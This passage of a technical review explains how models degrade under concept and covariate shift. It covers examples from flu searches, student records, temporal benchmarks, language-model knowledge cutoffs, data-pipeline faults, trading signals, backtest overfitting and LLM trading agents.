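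A correlation can also hold for years and then vanish because a third factor has changed. Yao, Choi and colleagues mention a model that estimated flu incidence from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted double the true incidence. A common explanation is that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu symptoms. If x is a search, y is whether the searcher has flu and z is whether the news prompted the search, then

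P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) · P(z|x)

Suppose 40% of the people who search unprompted have flu, compared with 5% of those prompted by the news. If the news prompts 10% of searches, 36.5% of all searchers have flu. If it prompts 60%, only 19% do, and a model that still assumes 36.5% predicts nearly twice the true number of cases. The flu rate within each group has not changed, so a model that also received the share of searches prompted by the news as an input would have faced only a covariate shift. But while that share stays constant, developers can't tell from the data that it matters, so they have little reason to record it.

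### How far back the training data should go

When a relationship drifts, old examples become misleading, but discarding them leaves fewer to learn from. Suppose a quantity rises by δ per period, and each observation has independent noise with standard deviation σ. A forecaster estimates the current value by averaging the last n observations.

Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to σ²/n. However, the observations are on average about n/2 periods old, so the estimate lags behind by about δn/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

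E(n) ≈ σ²/n + δ²n²/4

The error is lowest where the derivative is zero, which requires σ²/n² = δ²n/2. The best window is therefore

n = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives about 27 periods.

| Periods averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 60 | 0.017 | 0.090 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |

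The drift per period is only a hundredth of the noise, too small to see from one observation to the next. Yet averaging 60 periods is slightly worse than averaging 10, and averaging 100 gives almost five times the error of averaging 27. Old data can therefore increase the error even when every old observation was correct. If the drift were eight times faster, the best window would be a quarter as long, about 7 periods instead of 27.

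Data from before a sudden jump can still help if there is little data from after it. With σ = 1 and five observations since the jump, their average has an expected squared error of 0.2. Including five observations from before the jump halves the error from noise to 0.1 but adds the square of half the jump. The older data therefore helps only if the jump is smaller than about 0.63. When changes recur, data from the same season a year ago may be more useful than data from last month.

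Vela and colleagues describe the same trade-off as one between "recent enough" and "large enough" training data. They trained a neural network on either three months or a full year of weather data from Basel. When trained on three months, the network made errors that followed the seasons more closely and reached higher peaks.

The trade-off also appears when people use a model's past scores to predict its future ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) reports such predictions for 19 open-weight language models on 12 dated datasets. Predicting next year's accuracy from the latest year alone gave about a third less error than averaging all earlier years. For monthly scores, which are noisier, using only the latest month gave about a fifth less error than averaging all earlier months. Every forecasting method that modeled the series of monthly scores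 had even lower error, as one would expect if a single month is too short a window.

### Twelve years of student records

Yao, Tang and colleagues (*When the Past Misleads*, 2025) tested whether training on longer histories makes predictions worse in more realistic settings. They first simulated 50 periods with 5,000 cases each. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, on a window ending just before the last period. They then extended the window further into the past and measured the model's AUROC on the last period.

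Without any shift, a longer window of historical data raised AUROC slightly at first and then made no difference. With covariate shift alone, AUROC also stayed flat. With concept shift alone, it was stable at first and then declined steadily as the window grew. In a regression of AUROC on measured shift, the coefficient was −0.40 for concept shift and a statistically insignificant −0.0001 for covariate shift.

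The labels came from a logistic model, so the logistic regression had the right form and covariate shift could hardly have done much harm here.

The researchers then studied the records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in one southern US state between 2010 and 2021. They trained models to predict whether a first-year student would re-enroll the following fall, using data that ended in 2020 and started in progressively earlier years, and tested them all on the 2021 entrants. Adding older years made little difference at some colleges, brought a steady but modest improvement at others, and at a third group first raised accuracy and then lowered it.

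Across all colleges and windows, neither type of shift had a statistically significant main effect on AUROC. When Yao, Tang and colleagues divided the training sets into three groups by size, the coefficient for concept shift was −0.54 (p = 0.003) in the group with the largest sets. They suggest that noise hides the effect in smaller training sets. This is plausible, but they split the data only after finding no significant effect in the full sample, so the result is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Because there was only one test year, it is also unclear whether slow drift or the pandemic made older records less useful.

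They also conclude that the two shifts can compound each other, because their interaction was significant and positive in larger training sets. But they measured AUROC, where higher is better, so a positive interaction suggests that each shift weakened the other's harm. Their simulations support this reading, since AUROC declined less with both shifts than with concept shift alone.

Concept shift can also affect some groups more than others. When it affected only one of two simulated groups, extending the training window made predictions worse for that group and better for the other, because the older data moved the shared model toward the stable relationship. In the college data, groups defined by gender and ethnicity that differed more in concept shift also differed more in AUROC (p = 0.002), while differences in covariate shift showed no such association.

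### Benchmarks built from dated data

Wild-Time, from 2022, is the best-known benchmark for change over time, with six tasks drawn from five datasets. For each task, Yao, Choi and colleagues trained one model on data from before a cutoff year and another on data from all years, then tested both on the same later data. They report accuracy for every task except predicting deaths in hospital, for which they report AUROC.

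| Task | Tested on the training years | Tested on later years | Trained on all years, tested on later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of students in yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 57.2% |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| News category from a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 78.1% |
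| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 52.1% |

The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the losses in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores. Training on all years recovers most of the loss in five tasks, which suggests that the mismatch between training and test years caused most of it. The paper treats this check as successful for every task, but training on all years lowers accuracy for hospital readmission, so the drop there needs another explanation. The hospital test years, 2014 to 2019, include the switch to ICD-10, which may explain part of the large drop in accuracy when predicting deaths.

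Wild-Time includes only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially and gradually, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. It leaves out a drug-discovery dataset because the loss there was sudden. Accuracy didn't always decline steadily with time. Models trained on yearbook portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some older hairstyles had returned.

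Vela and colleagues studied what they call AI aging by applying four standard types of model to 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 deployments with random start dates. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data, tested it after a random delay and divided its squared error by its error at the time of training. They report that models degraded over time in 91% of the combinations. Some got worse gradually, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error stayed low but the errors became more variable.

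A trained model computes the same function every day, so its expected error can change only if the data change. Some researchers argue that model aging is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain, because one model can fail on a dataset where another keeps working. That conclusion seems too strong, because models depend on different parts of the data and so can respond differently to the same drift. A random forest, for example, predicts averages of its training labels, so it can never predict a value above the highest of them. Steady growth in the data is enough to make it fail, while a linear model might follow the growth.

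*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared how quickly different types of model lose accuracy. On yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, the best convolutional networks dropped 14 points, from about 93% on portraits from the training period to 79% on later ones. A small network with no built-in assumptions about how pixels are arranged dropped only 7 points, from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate are often tied to their period and become outdated first.

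The more accurate networks were still 17 points ahead on later portraits, on average. Relative to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, they lost about a third of their advantage, and the small network lost slightly more than a third of its own. The ranking reversed at the longest time gaps, but by then every model was close to guessing. The case for choosing a less accurate model is therefore weak unless the model has to work for decades without retraining.

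Holzinger and Colletti also tested large pretrained networks, training only a new last layer. These lost 8 to 10 points on the portraits. However, the pretraining data for many of them included recent web images, so the "future" portraits may not have been entirely new to them.

### When the task itself gets harder

To separate harder cases from mismatch, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, compare an old model with one trained on the target period:

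g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Around 1970, one model's accuracy on yearbook portraits dropped from 99% in its own period to 77% in later ones. That was about 90% of the accuracy of models trained on the later periods, so those models must have scored only about 86%. By this measure, about 13 of the 22 points lost reflect harder portraits, and the other 9 reflect the mismatch between the training and test periods.

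The 90% figure overstates how well the old model did, because guessing would score 50/86, or 58%, on the same scale. The comparison also depends on how good the newer models are. If a single period has too few portraits to train on, the newer models will score poorly and the task will seem harder than it is. The Wild-Time model trained on all years reached 94.6% on portraits from after 1970, although that figure also covers later decades, which may have been easier.

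Thomas and colleagues trained small language models with 411 million parameters, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from every year. To adjust for how hard each year's text is to predict, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year from each model's loss. The resulting excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between training and test. It was larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older, probably because text mentions events from earlier years but can't mention those from later years.

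### Language models beyond their training period

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. Questions asked after that date can involve both concept shift and covariate shift. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister of Japan?" changes over time although the wording stays the same, which is concept shift. A question about a new product is an example of covariate shift because it contains a name the model has never seen.

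*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models trained only on historical text, using descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models assigned lower probability to descriptions of events from around their training cutoff dates onward. Llama 3.1, a modern model trained on text from the whole period, showed no such drop, so the later descriptions were not simply harder to predict.

In modern language models, accuracy often declines gradually as the facts tested become more recent. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, about financial facts that became public that month. They fit each model's monthly accuracy with a high plateau, a straight decline and a low plateau. Models differ in when they reach the low plateau and in how precisely the questions locate that date. *Large Language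 Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy declines roughly linearly with the year of a medical guideline, without a sharp drop at the training cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event or a guideline for years, so the training data contain relatively little about the last months they cover.

For *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) generated 31,510 questions from daily news between 2020 and 2024. Over that period, the accuracy of the language models they tested fell by an average of 21.6% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Accuracy declined both before and after the models' training cutoffs, even when the models had access to recent news articles. Part of the decline reflects a change in task, because a model may be able to answer questions about events before its cutoff from its training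 data but has to forecast later events.

Models also differ in what they do when they don't know the answer. *LLMLagBench* (2025) finds that some models refuse to answer only 13% of questions, and others 99%, about events after the point where their scores drop. A refusal at least alerts the user to the gap. Language models that check citations can make a less visible error. *HALLMARK* (2026) finds that many of them flag genuine papers as fake more often when the papers appeared after the model's training cutoff. Two models with later cutoffs did not show this increase, which suggests that the newer papers were not inherently harder to verify.

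Sometimes the data can't show why a model does worse on newer examples. Several language models in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) did worse on puzzles from after April 2026 than on older ones. The models may have seen the older puzzles in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Three of the models have stated training cutoffs in June 2026, so the cutoff can't explain their lower scores. With only 56 recent puzzles, most of the drops could also be due to chance.

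A model's scores can vary with the date of a question even when all the questions come from before its training cutoff. Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models did better on more recent questions in a set of news questions covering 2007 to 2020. The same models did worse on more recent papers when predicting scientific citations.

### Faults that look like changes in the world

A model receives only what a data pipeline has recorded about the world, and the pipeline can change too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The service counts how often each user listens by joining a table of users to a table of listening events. If the join fails for some users, the pipeline fills in zeros, and those users appear to have stopped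 listening.

Suppose 10% of users are inactive and 70% of them leave, while only 5% of active users leave. If the join fails for half of all users and their activity is recorded as zero, the share of users with a recorded zero rises from 10% to 55%. Most of these users are active, so only about 17% of them leave, down from 70%. This is a concept shift in the recorded data, although the users' behavior hasn't changed.

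Engineers need to know which of the two has happened before they respond. If users have really become less active, retraining may help. If the join has failed, they should repair it instead, since retraining on the most recent data would train the model to give little weight to a zero.

The distinction also matters for estimating a model's accuracy before the company knows who has left. Leest and colleagues compared two methods. Reweighting assumes that the mix of users has changed, so it gives more weight to older records that resemble the new ones. Optimal transport assumes that only the recording has changed, so it matches each new record to an old one and reuses the old outcome. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

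| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed for half of the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only when its assumption holds. When the assumption is wrong, it does worse than assuming that nothing has changed.

Leest and colleagues propose using the pipeline's own records, such as whether each join succeeded, to reproduce the fault on older data with known outcomes. They then reweight that data to match the current users. In most of their tests this gave the most accurate estimates, but they had introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had already identified them. In a 12-week example, their method missed a sharp fall in accuracy when the actual rate at which subscribers left nearly doubled. The example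 also showed that the size of a fault does not reliably indicate its importance. In one week, a failed join affected a large share of users, but repairing it would have gained little, while correcting a mistake in how the pipeline labeled payment methods would have gained the most.

The mix of topics in the web text that Thomas and colleagues studied changed more in 2017 than in any other year. That year Common Crawl, the archive that supplied the text, began to collect pages from many more websites, and the number of distinct sites in the datasets doubled or tripled. Someone comparing text from before and after 2017 could easily mistake the effect of this wider coverage for a change in what people write about.

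## Market regimes and trading signals that fade

A trading signal that works can fade because people trade on it, and their trades change share prices. If a model correctly predicts that certain stocks will rise next month, its users buy them now. Their buying raises the prices at once and leaves less of a rise for next month.

Markets are also hard to learn from because the signals are weak and there is only one history. Traders usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of data before that ratio lies two standard errors above zero. Developers of an image classifier can check a doubtful result by collecting more photographs, but a trader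 has to wait years for more data, and by then the market may have changed.

### A signal that changes sign

A market regime is a period in which returns, volatility and correlations follow a roughly stable pattern. The usual mathematical description is a regime-switching model, which James Hamilton introduced in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series and the Business Cycle* (1989) to describe expansions and recessions in the US economy. In such a model, the market is always in one of a few regimes, nobody can observe which one, and the chance of a switch depends only on the current regime.

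Suppose a calm market has a 2% chance of entering stress each month, and a stressed market has an 18% chance of calming down. Calm periods then last 50 months on average and stressed periods 5.6 months, so 90% of months are calm. Now take a signal whose effect on the next month's return is +1 in calm periods and −2 in stress. If the signal varies equally in both regimes, a linear regression on all the data estimates an effect of

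0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

This is the best single number for the training distribution, but it has the wrong sign in stressed months. If the signal has a variance of 1, a trader who bets in proportion to the forecast gains 0.7 in an average calm month and loses 1.4 in an average stressed one. The average gain over all months is 0.49, so the strategy looks good in a backtest, a simulation on past data. It loses money if more than a third of months are stressed. Another century of data with the same mix of calm and stressed months would still give an estimate of about 0.7.

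The estimated effect can also have the wrong sign for calm months. Regression gives more weight to periods when the signal varies more, and many signals vary more during market stress. If this signal's standard deviation were three times as high in stress as in calm months, the estimated effect would be −0.5, and the model would predict the wrong direction in the 90% of months that are calm.

A trader who knows about the regimes can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of stress each month. Suppose a large loss is ten times as likely in a stressed month as in a calm one. After a clearly calm month, the chance that the next month is stressed is 2%. If that month brings a large loss, the probability that it was stressed rises to only 17%. A second large loss in a row raises the probability of stress to 65%. If p is the probability that the coming month is stressed, the best estimate of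 the signal's effect is 1 − 3p, which is negative when p exceeds one third. The trader therefore bets the wrong way in the first two stressed months and reverses the bet only for the third, when the average stressed period is about a third over.

If the regime were one of the model's inputs, a change in the share of stressed months would be a covariate shift. Because the regime is hidden, the change is a concept shift, as with the flu searches in the previous section. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, gives an exact formula for the damage:

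change in expected loss = (stress share in use − stress share in training) × (loss in stress − loss in calm)

In the example, the squared error beyond unavoidable noise is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 in calm months and (−2 − 0.7)² = 7.29 in stressed ones. If the share of stressed months rises from 10% to 30%, the average error rises by 0.2 × 7.2 = 1.44, from 0.81 to 2.25.

Poudel tested a penalty built on this formula with 25 years of data on stock indices from around the world. When the calculation used the actual share of crisis periods after training, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the losses of accuracy. When it used only the training data, there was no significant correlation, because training data can show how differently a model performs in a crisis but not how common crises will be later.

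### August 2007 and the spring of 2009

In the week of August 6, 2007, a number of hedge funds that used computer models to pick stocks suffered unprecedented losses. Many were market neutral. They bought the stocks their models ranked highest and sold short a similar amount of the lowest-ranked ones, so a rise or fall in the overall market should hardly have affected them.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, suggest that the losses began when at least one large portfolio of this kind had to close its positions quickly, possibly because a lender demanded more collateral. A fund that does this sells the stocks that similar funds own and buys back the ones they have sold short, so prices move against all of them. Borrowing makes this worse. If a fund's positions total six times its capital and lose 5%, it has lost 30% of its capital. It then has to cut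 its positions by more than a quarter to return to the same leverage, and those trades cause further losses at similar funds.

In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated a market-making strategy, which earns money by buying from people in a hurry to sell and selling to people in a hurry to buy. The strategy made significant losses that week but was profitable before and after. Prices pushed down by a hurried sale usually recover, and the strategy profits from the recovery. When forced sales continue for days, prices keep falling and the same trade loses money. The funds' own trades were private, so this account rests on simulated strategies and data about fund returns. If it is right, the important variable was how many funds held the same positions with borrowed money, which a model trained on share prices would not have had as an input.

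The momentum crash of 2009 had more visible warning signs. Momentum strategies buy the stocks that have risen most over the past year and sell short those that have fallen most. From March to May 2009, the tenth of US stocks with the worst past returns rose 163%, while the tenth with the best rose 8%, according to Daniel and Moskowitz (2016) in *Momentum Crashes*. They found that such crashes tend to come when the market rebounds after a fall, while volatility is high.

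After a deep market fall, many of the worst performers are indebted companies close to bankruptcy, and their shares gain the most if the economy recovers. Suppose these shares move three times as much as the market and the past winners half as much. A 20% rebound then lifts the losers by 60% and the winners by 10%, so the momentum strategy loses 50 percentage points. The last momentum crash comparable to the one in 2009 was in the summer of 1932, so a model trained on the few decades before 2009 would have had no example that large.

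### Returns after publication

Periods of market stress end, but competition among traders can permanently weaken a signal. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured how much of a signal's return remains after academics publish it. They collected 97 variables that 80 studies had linked to stock returns, such as a company's size or its recent share price gains. For each variable, they simulated buying the 20% of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short the 20% with the lowest.

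They then compared average monthly returns in three periods. The return was 0.58% in the period covered by the original studies, which averaged 27 years, 0.40% in the almost five years between the end of that data and publication, and 0.26% in the 13 years of data available after publication. In a regression that compares each variable with its own earlier returns, the estimated declines were 26% before publication and 58% after it.

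The years between the end of the data and publication help separate three explanations:

- If a signal was a coincidence in the original data, its return should vanish as soon as those data end.
- If the return is compensation for a risk, it should continue after publication, because investors still dislike the risk.
- If the signal reflects a pricing mistake, its return should last until enough traders learn about it, and then decline.

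McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of coincidence, because some traders read drafts before publication and their trades may already have reduced the return. That makes the other 32 percentage points a lower limit on the effect of publication. The data rule out both a complete disappearance of the returns and no change.

Other measurements also point to competition, and coincidence would not obviously explain them. After publication, trading volume in the affected stocks rose, and so did short selling of the stocks with low predicted returns. Each strategy's returns became more correlated with those of other published strategies and less correlated with those of strategies not yet published. Returns fell less for stocks that are costly or risky to trade, such as those that are hard to sell quickly.

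Signals with higher original returns also declined more, but this is weaker evidence of the cause. High returns attract more traders and are also more likely to be partly luck, and either could explain the larger decline.

### Fading signals and false discoveries

The averages don't show whether any one signal was sound. A 26% decline could mean that every study overstated its return by about a quarter, or that about a quarter of the signals were worthless and the rest sound. The five years before publication are also too short to judge a signal by its own returns. If a strategy's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 3%, its average over 56 months has a standard error of 0.40 percentage points, which is as large as the average return in that period.

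A better test uses data that the discoverers did not look at, from before traders knew about the signal. This data can come from earlier decades or foreign markets. A signal that also works there is more likely to be a real pattern that competition later eroded than a coincidence.

*Predicting Factor Decay* (Lee, 2026) applies a version of this test to relationships between factors. A factor here is the return of a portfolio that buys one type of stock and shorts another, such as small companies against large ones (the size factor) or cheap companies against expensive ones (the value factor). Lee asked whether one factor's past returns help predict another's, so the study measures how these predictions decay, not how the factors' own returns do.

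Seven of 30 such pairs between 1990 and 2024 showed roughly exponential decay. Four of these predicted the size factor and had half-lives of 2.4 to 4.1 years. With a half-life of three years, a quarter of a signal remains after six years and 1.6% after 18.

For the main pair, in which value predicts size, Lee fitted the regime model to 1990–1995 and tested the prediction on 1996–2007. The prediction was significant in two of the three regimes in that period, but it was not significant in 2013–2024. A coincidence from the early 1990s should have failed in both periods, so the result favors decay over coincidence. But Lee chose this pair after looking at all 30 pairs, and chose the number of regimes using data up to 2012 or later, which weakens the test.

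The effect was small even at its strongest. Before 2008, past returns on value explained about 2% of the variation in returns on size during normal periods, and afterwards less than 0.01%. Lee also trained a model to predict which pairs would decay. It ranked pairs very well in cross-validation but was right about only six of ten held-out pairs. Its most important input was the initial strength of the signal, which again means that either luck or competition could explain the decay. Because the model had only seven cases of decay to learn from, Lee calls the results a source of hypotheses rather than confirmation.

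### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

False discoveries are common because testing a strategy on past data costs almost nothing. Suppose a researcher tries N independent strategies, none of which has any skill, on T years of data. Each measured Sharpe ratio is then a random draw with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√T. The expected value of the best one is approximately

(1/√T) × [ √(2 ln N) − (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 ln N)) ]

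where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. For 100 strategies the bracket comes to 2.56, so with five years of data the best strategy has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.1. Its expected ratio in the sixth year is zero.

Trying 1,000 strategies instead of 100 raises the expected best result to about 1.5. Testing 100 strategies on 20 years of data instead of 5 lowers it to about 0.6. It is much easier to run ten times as many trials, which a computer can do overnight, than to get another 15 years of data.

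This is overfitting in the strict sense. More data from the same source would fix it, but no more exists. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in Kaggle competitions, as described in the first section, but luck affects results much less on large test sets than on five years of returns.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) simulated the search with ten years of random daily returns. The simulation picked the strategy with the largest t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) in one part of the data, then tested it on a later part. The table shows the absolute values of the t-statistics.

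| Strategies tried | Best t-statistic when chosen | The same strategy later | Chance that the best looks significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

A strategy without skill has an average t-statistic of 0.80 if one ignores the sign, so nothing of the apparent success survived the search.

Real searches try many similar strategies, so a lucky result is less likely than the number of strategies suggests. When Nikolopoulos simulated 500 strategies made up of ten strategies copied 50 times each, the best did only about as well as the best of ten. But judging similarity by predictions can understate the number of independent trials. In another simulation, 400 settings of one machine learning model gave such similar predictions that a standard formula treated them as about three independent trials.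 Their best t-statistic averaged 2.56, which is what about 50 independent trials would produce. Small differences between predictions can become large differences between trades, because a rule such as "buy if the score exceeds a threshold" can produce opposite decisions from nearly equal scores.

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) proposes a check that needs no formula for the number of trials. It divides the history into, say, 16 blocks and considers all 12,870 ways of choosing eight of them. For each choice, it finds the strategy that did best in those eight blocks and ranks it against the others in the remaining eight. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices for which that strategy ranks in the bottom half. This share should be about 50% if no strategy has skill and close to zero if one is clearly better than the rest.

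The check requires the returns of every strategy the researcher tried, including the discarded ones. It also can't detect that a signal has faded. A signal that worked throughout the 1990s and 2000s would pass easily, even if competition had since removed it, because all 16 blocks come from the period when it worked.

### Placebo markets

Nikolopoulos also proposes testing the whole research process on artificial markets with no exploitable patterns. A researcher runs the same data preparation, tuning and trading rules on each market. If the process still shows significant profits on later data, it must be flawed.

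One of these five markets has purely random returns, two have volatility that changes over time, and one has returns that all depend on a common factor. In the fifth, as in real price records, prices jump back and forth because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. A poorly designed backtest counts these jumps as profit, although no trader could earn it.

Nikolopoulos trained a neural network to trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. After 2015 it beat holding the fund by 0.39% a year, which was far from significant (p = 0.93). It had a position on 69% of calm days and 89% of volatile days because volatile inputs pushed its scores past the trading threshold more often. The same process behaved similarly on artificial data with changing volatility and no predictable returns, with positions on 69% of calm days and 79% of volatile days. The higher rate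 on volatile days therefore isn't evidence that the network was responding to opportunities.

According to the abstract, the case studies confirm that many apparent findings are artifacts, but two of the three showed no such problem. In one, a strategy that traded groups of stocks sorted by size and value kept a significant return after adjustment for three well-known factors. In the other, a volatility forecast, the faulty practice of mixing past and future data during validation hardly changed the measured accuracy.

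A researcher can also miss a real signal by insisting on significant results in later data. When Nikolopoulos planted a weak signal that was active only after very large price moves, the test detected it in 4.8% of simulations, no better than the 5% false-alarm rate expected without any signal.

### Information from the future

A backtest has look-ahead bias when it uses information that was not available at the time of the decision. This can happen even when a model trains on earlier years and trades in later ones. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this bias by introducing one error at a time into a correct backtest. They tested six types of model on large US and Chinese companies from 2016 to 2024. In the correct backtest, the models used data up to the end of one day and traded at the next day's opening price. Their Sharpe ratios ranged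 from −0.20 to 0.93.

Two errors greatly inflated the results. For a simple linear model of US stocks that traded over five-day periods, the correct Sharpe ratio was 0.68. Computing moving averages centered on the current day, which include prices from later days, raised it by 19.4. Trading at a day's opening price using that day's high, low and closing prices raised it by 21.7.

The other three errors made little difference in most cases. For example, scaling the inputs with an average from the whole period changed the linear model's Sharpe ratio by less than 0.01. Look-ahead bias therefore matters most when the leaked information reveals the returns the model has to predict. A Sharpe ratio of 20 would make any trader suspicious, but a partial leak that raised the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 might not.

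Language models have a form of look-ahead bias that no check of the input data can find. If a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2024 to trade as if it were 2018, its weights still contain information about the pandemic and about which technology companies did well. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias.

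Giving the model old documents to read does not solve the problem. Kong and colleagues point out that publishers edit web pages without changing their dates, and that search engines rank pages partly by how important they later turned out to be. They cite a study in which searches restricted to documents from before 2020 still returned content shaped by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

Testing a strategy only on dates after its language model's training cutoff keeps outcomes the model learned in training from leaking into the test, but leaves little data. After one year, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1. An excellent strategy with a true ratio of 1 needs four years of data to reach two standard errors above zero, and by then its language model is obsolete.

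Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the memory while the model is answering. They run the model twice for each decision. The first run includes the financial data for that date, while the second has only the company's name, the date and an instruction to recall what happened. They then combine the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

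Suppose the log-odds of "buy" over "sell" are 2 based on the data, a probability of 88%, and 3 based on memory alone. With α = 1, the adjusted log-odds are 4 − 3 = 1, and the probability of "buy" falls to 73%. The method sets α separately for each company and date. α is high when the model is unusually confident about that date from memory, and zero when it isn't.

In backtests of five very large companies from 2010 to 2020, the correction changed returns by an average of −67.1% for the model it affected most. In 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, average Sharpe ratios with and without the correction differed by no more than 0.10 for the three largest of the five models tested. The method is designed to switch off when the model has no memory of a date. The 2025 results show that it does switch off, but not that it removed only memory from the earlier years. A comparison of eleven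 models gives some further support, since the correlation between their rankings in 2010–2020 and in 2025 rose from 0.78 to 0.85 with the correction, but eleven models are too few to give that difference much weight.

### Language models as traders

The most thorough long-run test of trading with language models is *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had mostly tested their systems for a year or less on a handful of famous stocks. Li, Kim and colleagues compared two of these systems, FinMem and FinAgent, with simple trading rules, statistical forecasts and reinforcement learning, and charged every strategy a commission. Both systems read prices and news and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock.

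They first reran FinMem on October 2022 to April 2023, the period for which its developers had reported success. The developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla while the share price fell 20%. In the new runs, FinMem gained 20% on Tesla using the language model GPT-4o-mini and 5% using the larger GPT-4o. On Microsoft, it lost 7% with the smaller model and gained 13% with the larger one, while holding the stock returned 21%.

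Extending the test to 2004–2024 removed most of the remaining advantage. The two systems clearly had the highest returns on only one of the four original stocks, Tesla. FinAgent earned 60% a year on it, compared with 38% for holding the stock, but took more risk for each unit of return. On Netflix, holding the stock earned 24% a year, while the two systems earned 13% and 17%.

These four stocks are famous because they did well, so Li, Kim and colleagues also used fixed rules to choose stocks. The rules selected from the companies in the S&P 500 at the start of each test window, including those later delisted. The table shows results for stocks picked at random and for stocks picked because they had recently risen. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts from past values.

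| Strategy | Random stocks, annual return | Random stocks, Sharpe ratio | Recent winners, annual return | Recent winners, Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |

FinAgent had the highest return on recent winners, but its Sharpe ratio was far below ARIMA's. Neither system earned a significant return beyond what its market exposure would explain. FinMem also traded so much that commissions took a share five to nine times as large as FinAgent's.

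The language models were probably trained on text about much of the test period. This look-ahead bias should have improved their results, so it can't explain why they were poor. But both systems used models from 2024, and the study doesn't show how well current models would trade.

Li, Kim and colleagues called a year a bull market if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, a bear market if it fell by at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. In bull markets, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.61 for buying and holding, 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In bear markets, the averages were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97, respectively. They conclude that the systems are too cautious when prices rise and too aggressive when they fall. They also write that FinAgent halved the bear-market shortfall of buying and holding, but their figures show FinAgent doing worse than buying and holding in bear markets.

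The finding about bull markets is solid but not specific to language models, since none of the active strategies beat holding the stocks in those years. The evidence for the finding about bear markets is weak because only 2008 appears to meet the definition. In 2022, the index fell by slightly less than 20%. Even with many stocks, the test covers only one bear market, and the next one may look quite different.

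### Methods meant to withstand regime changes

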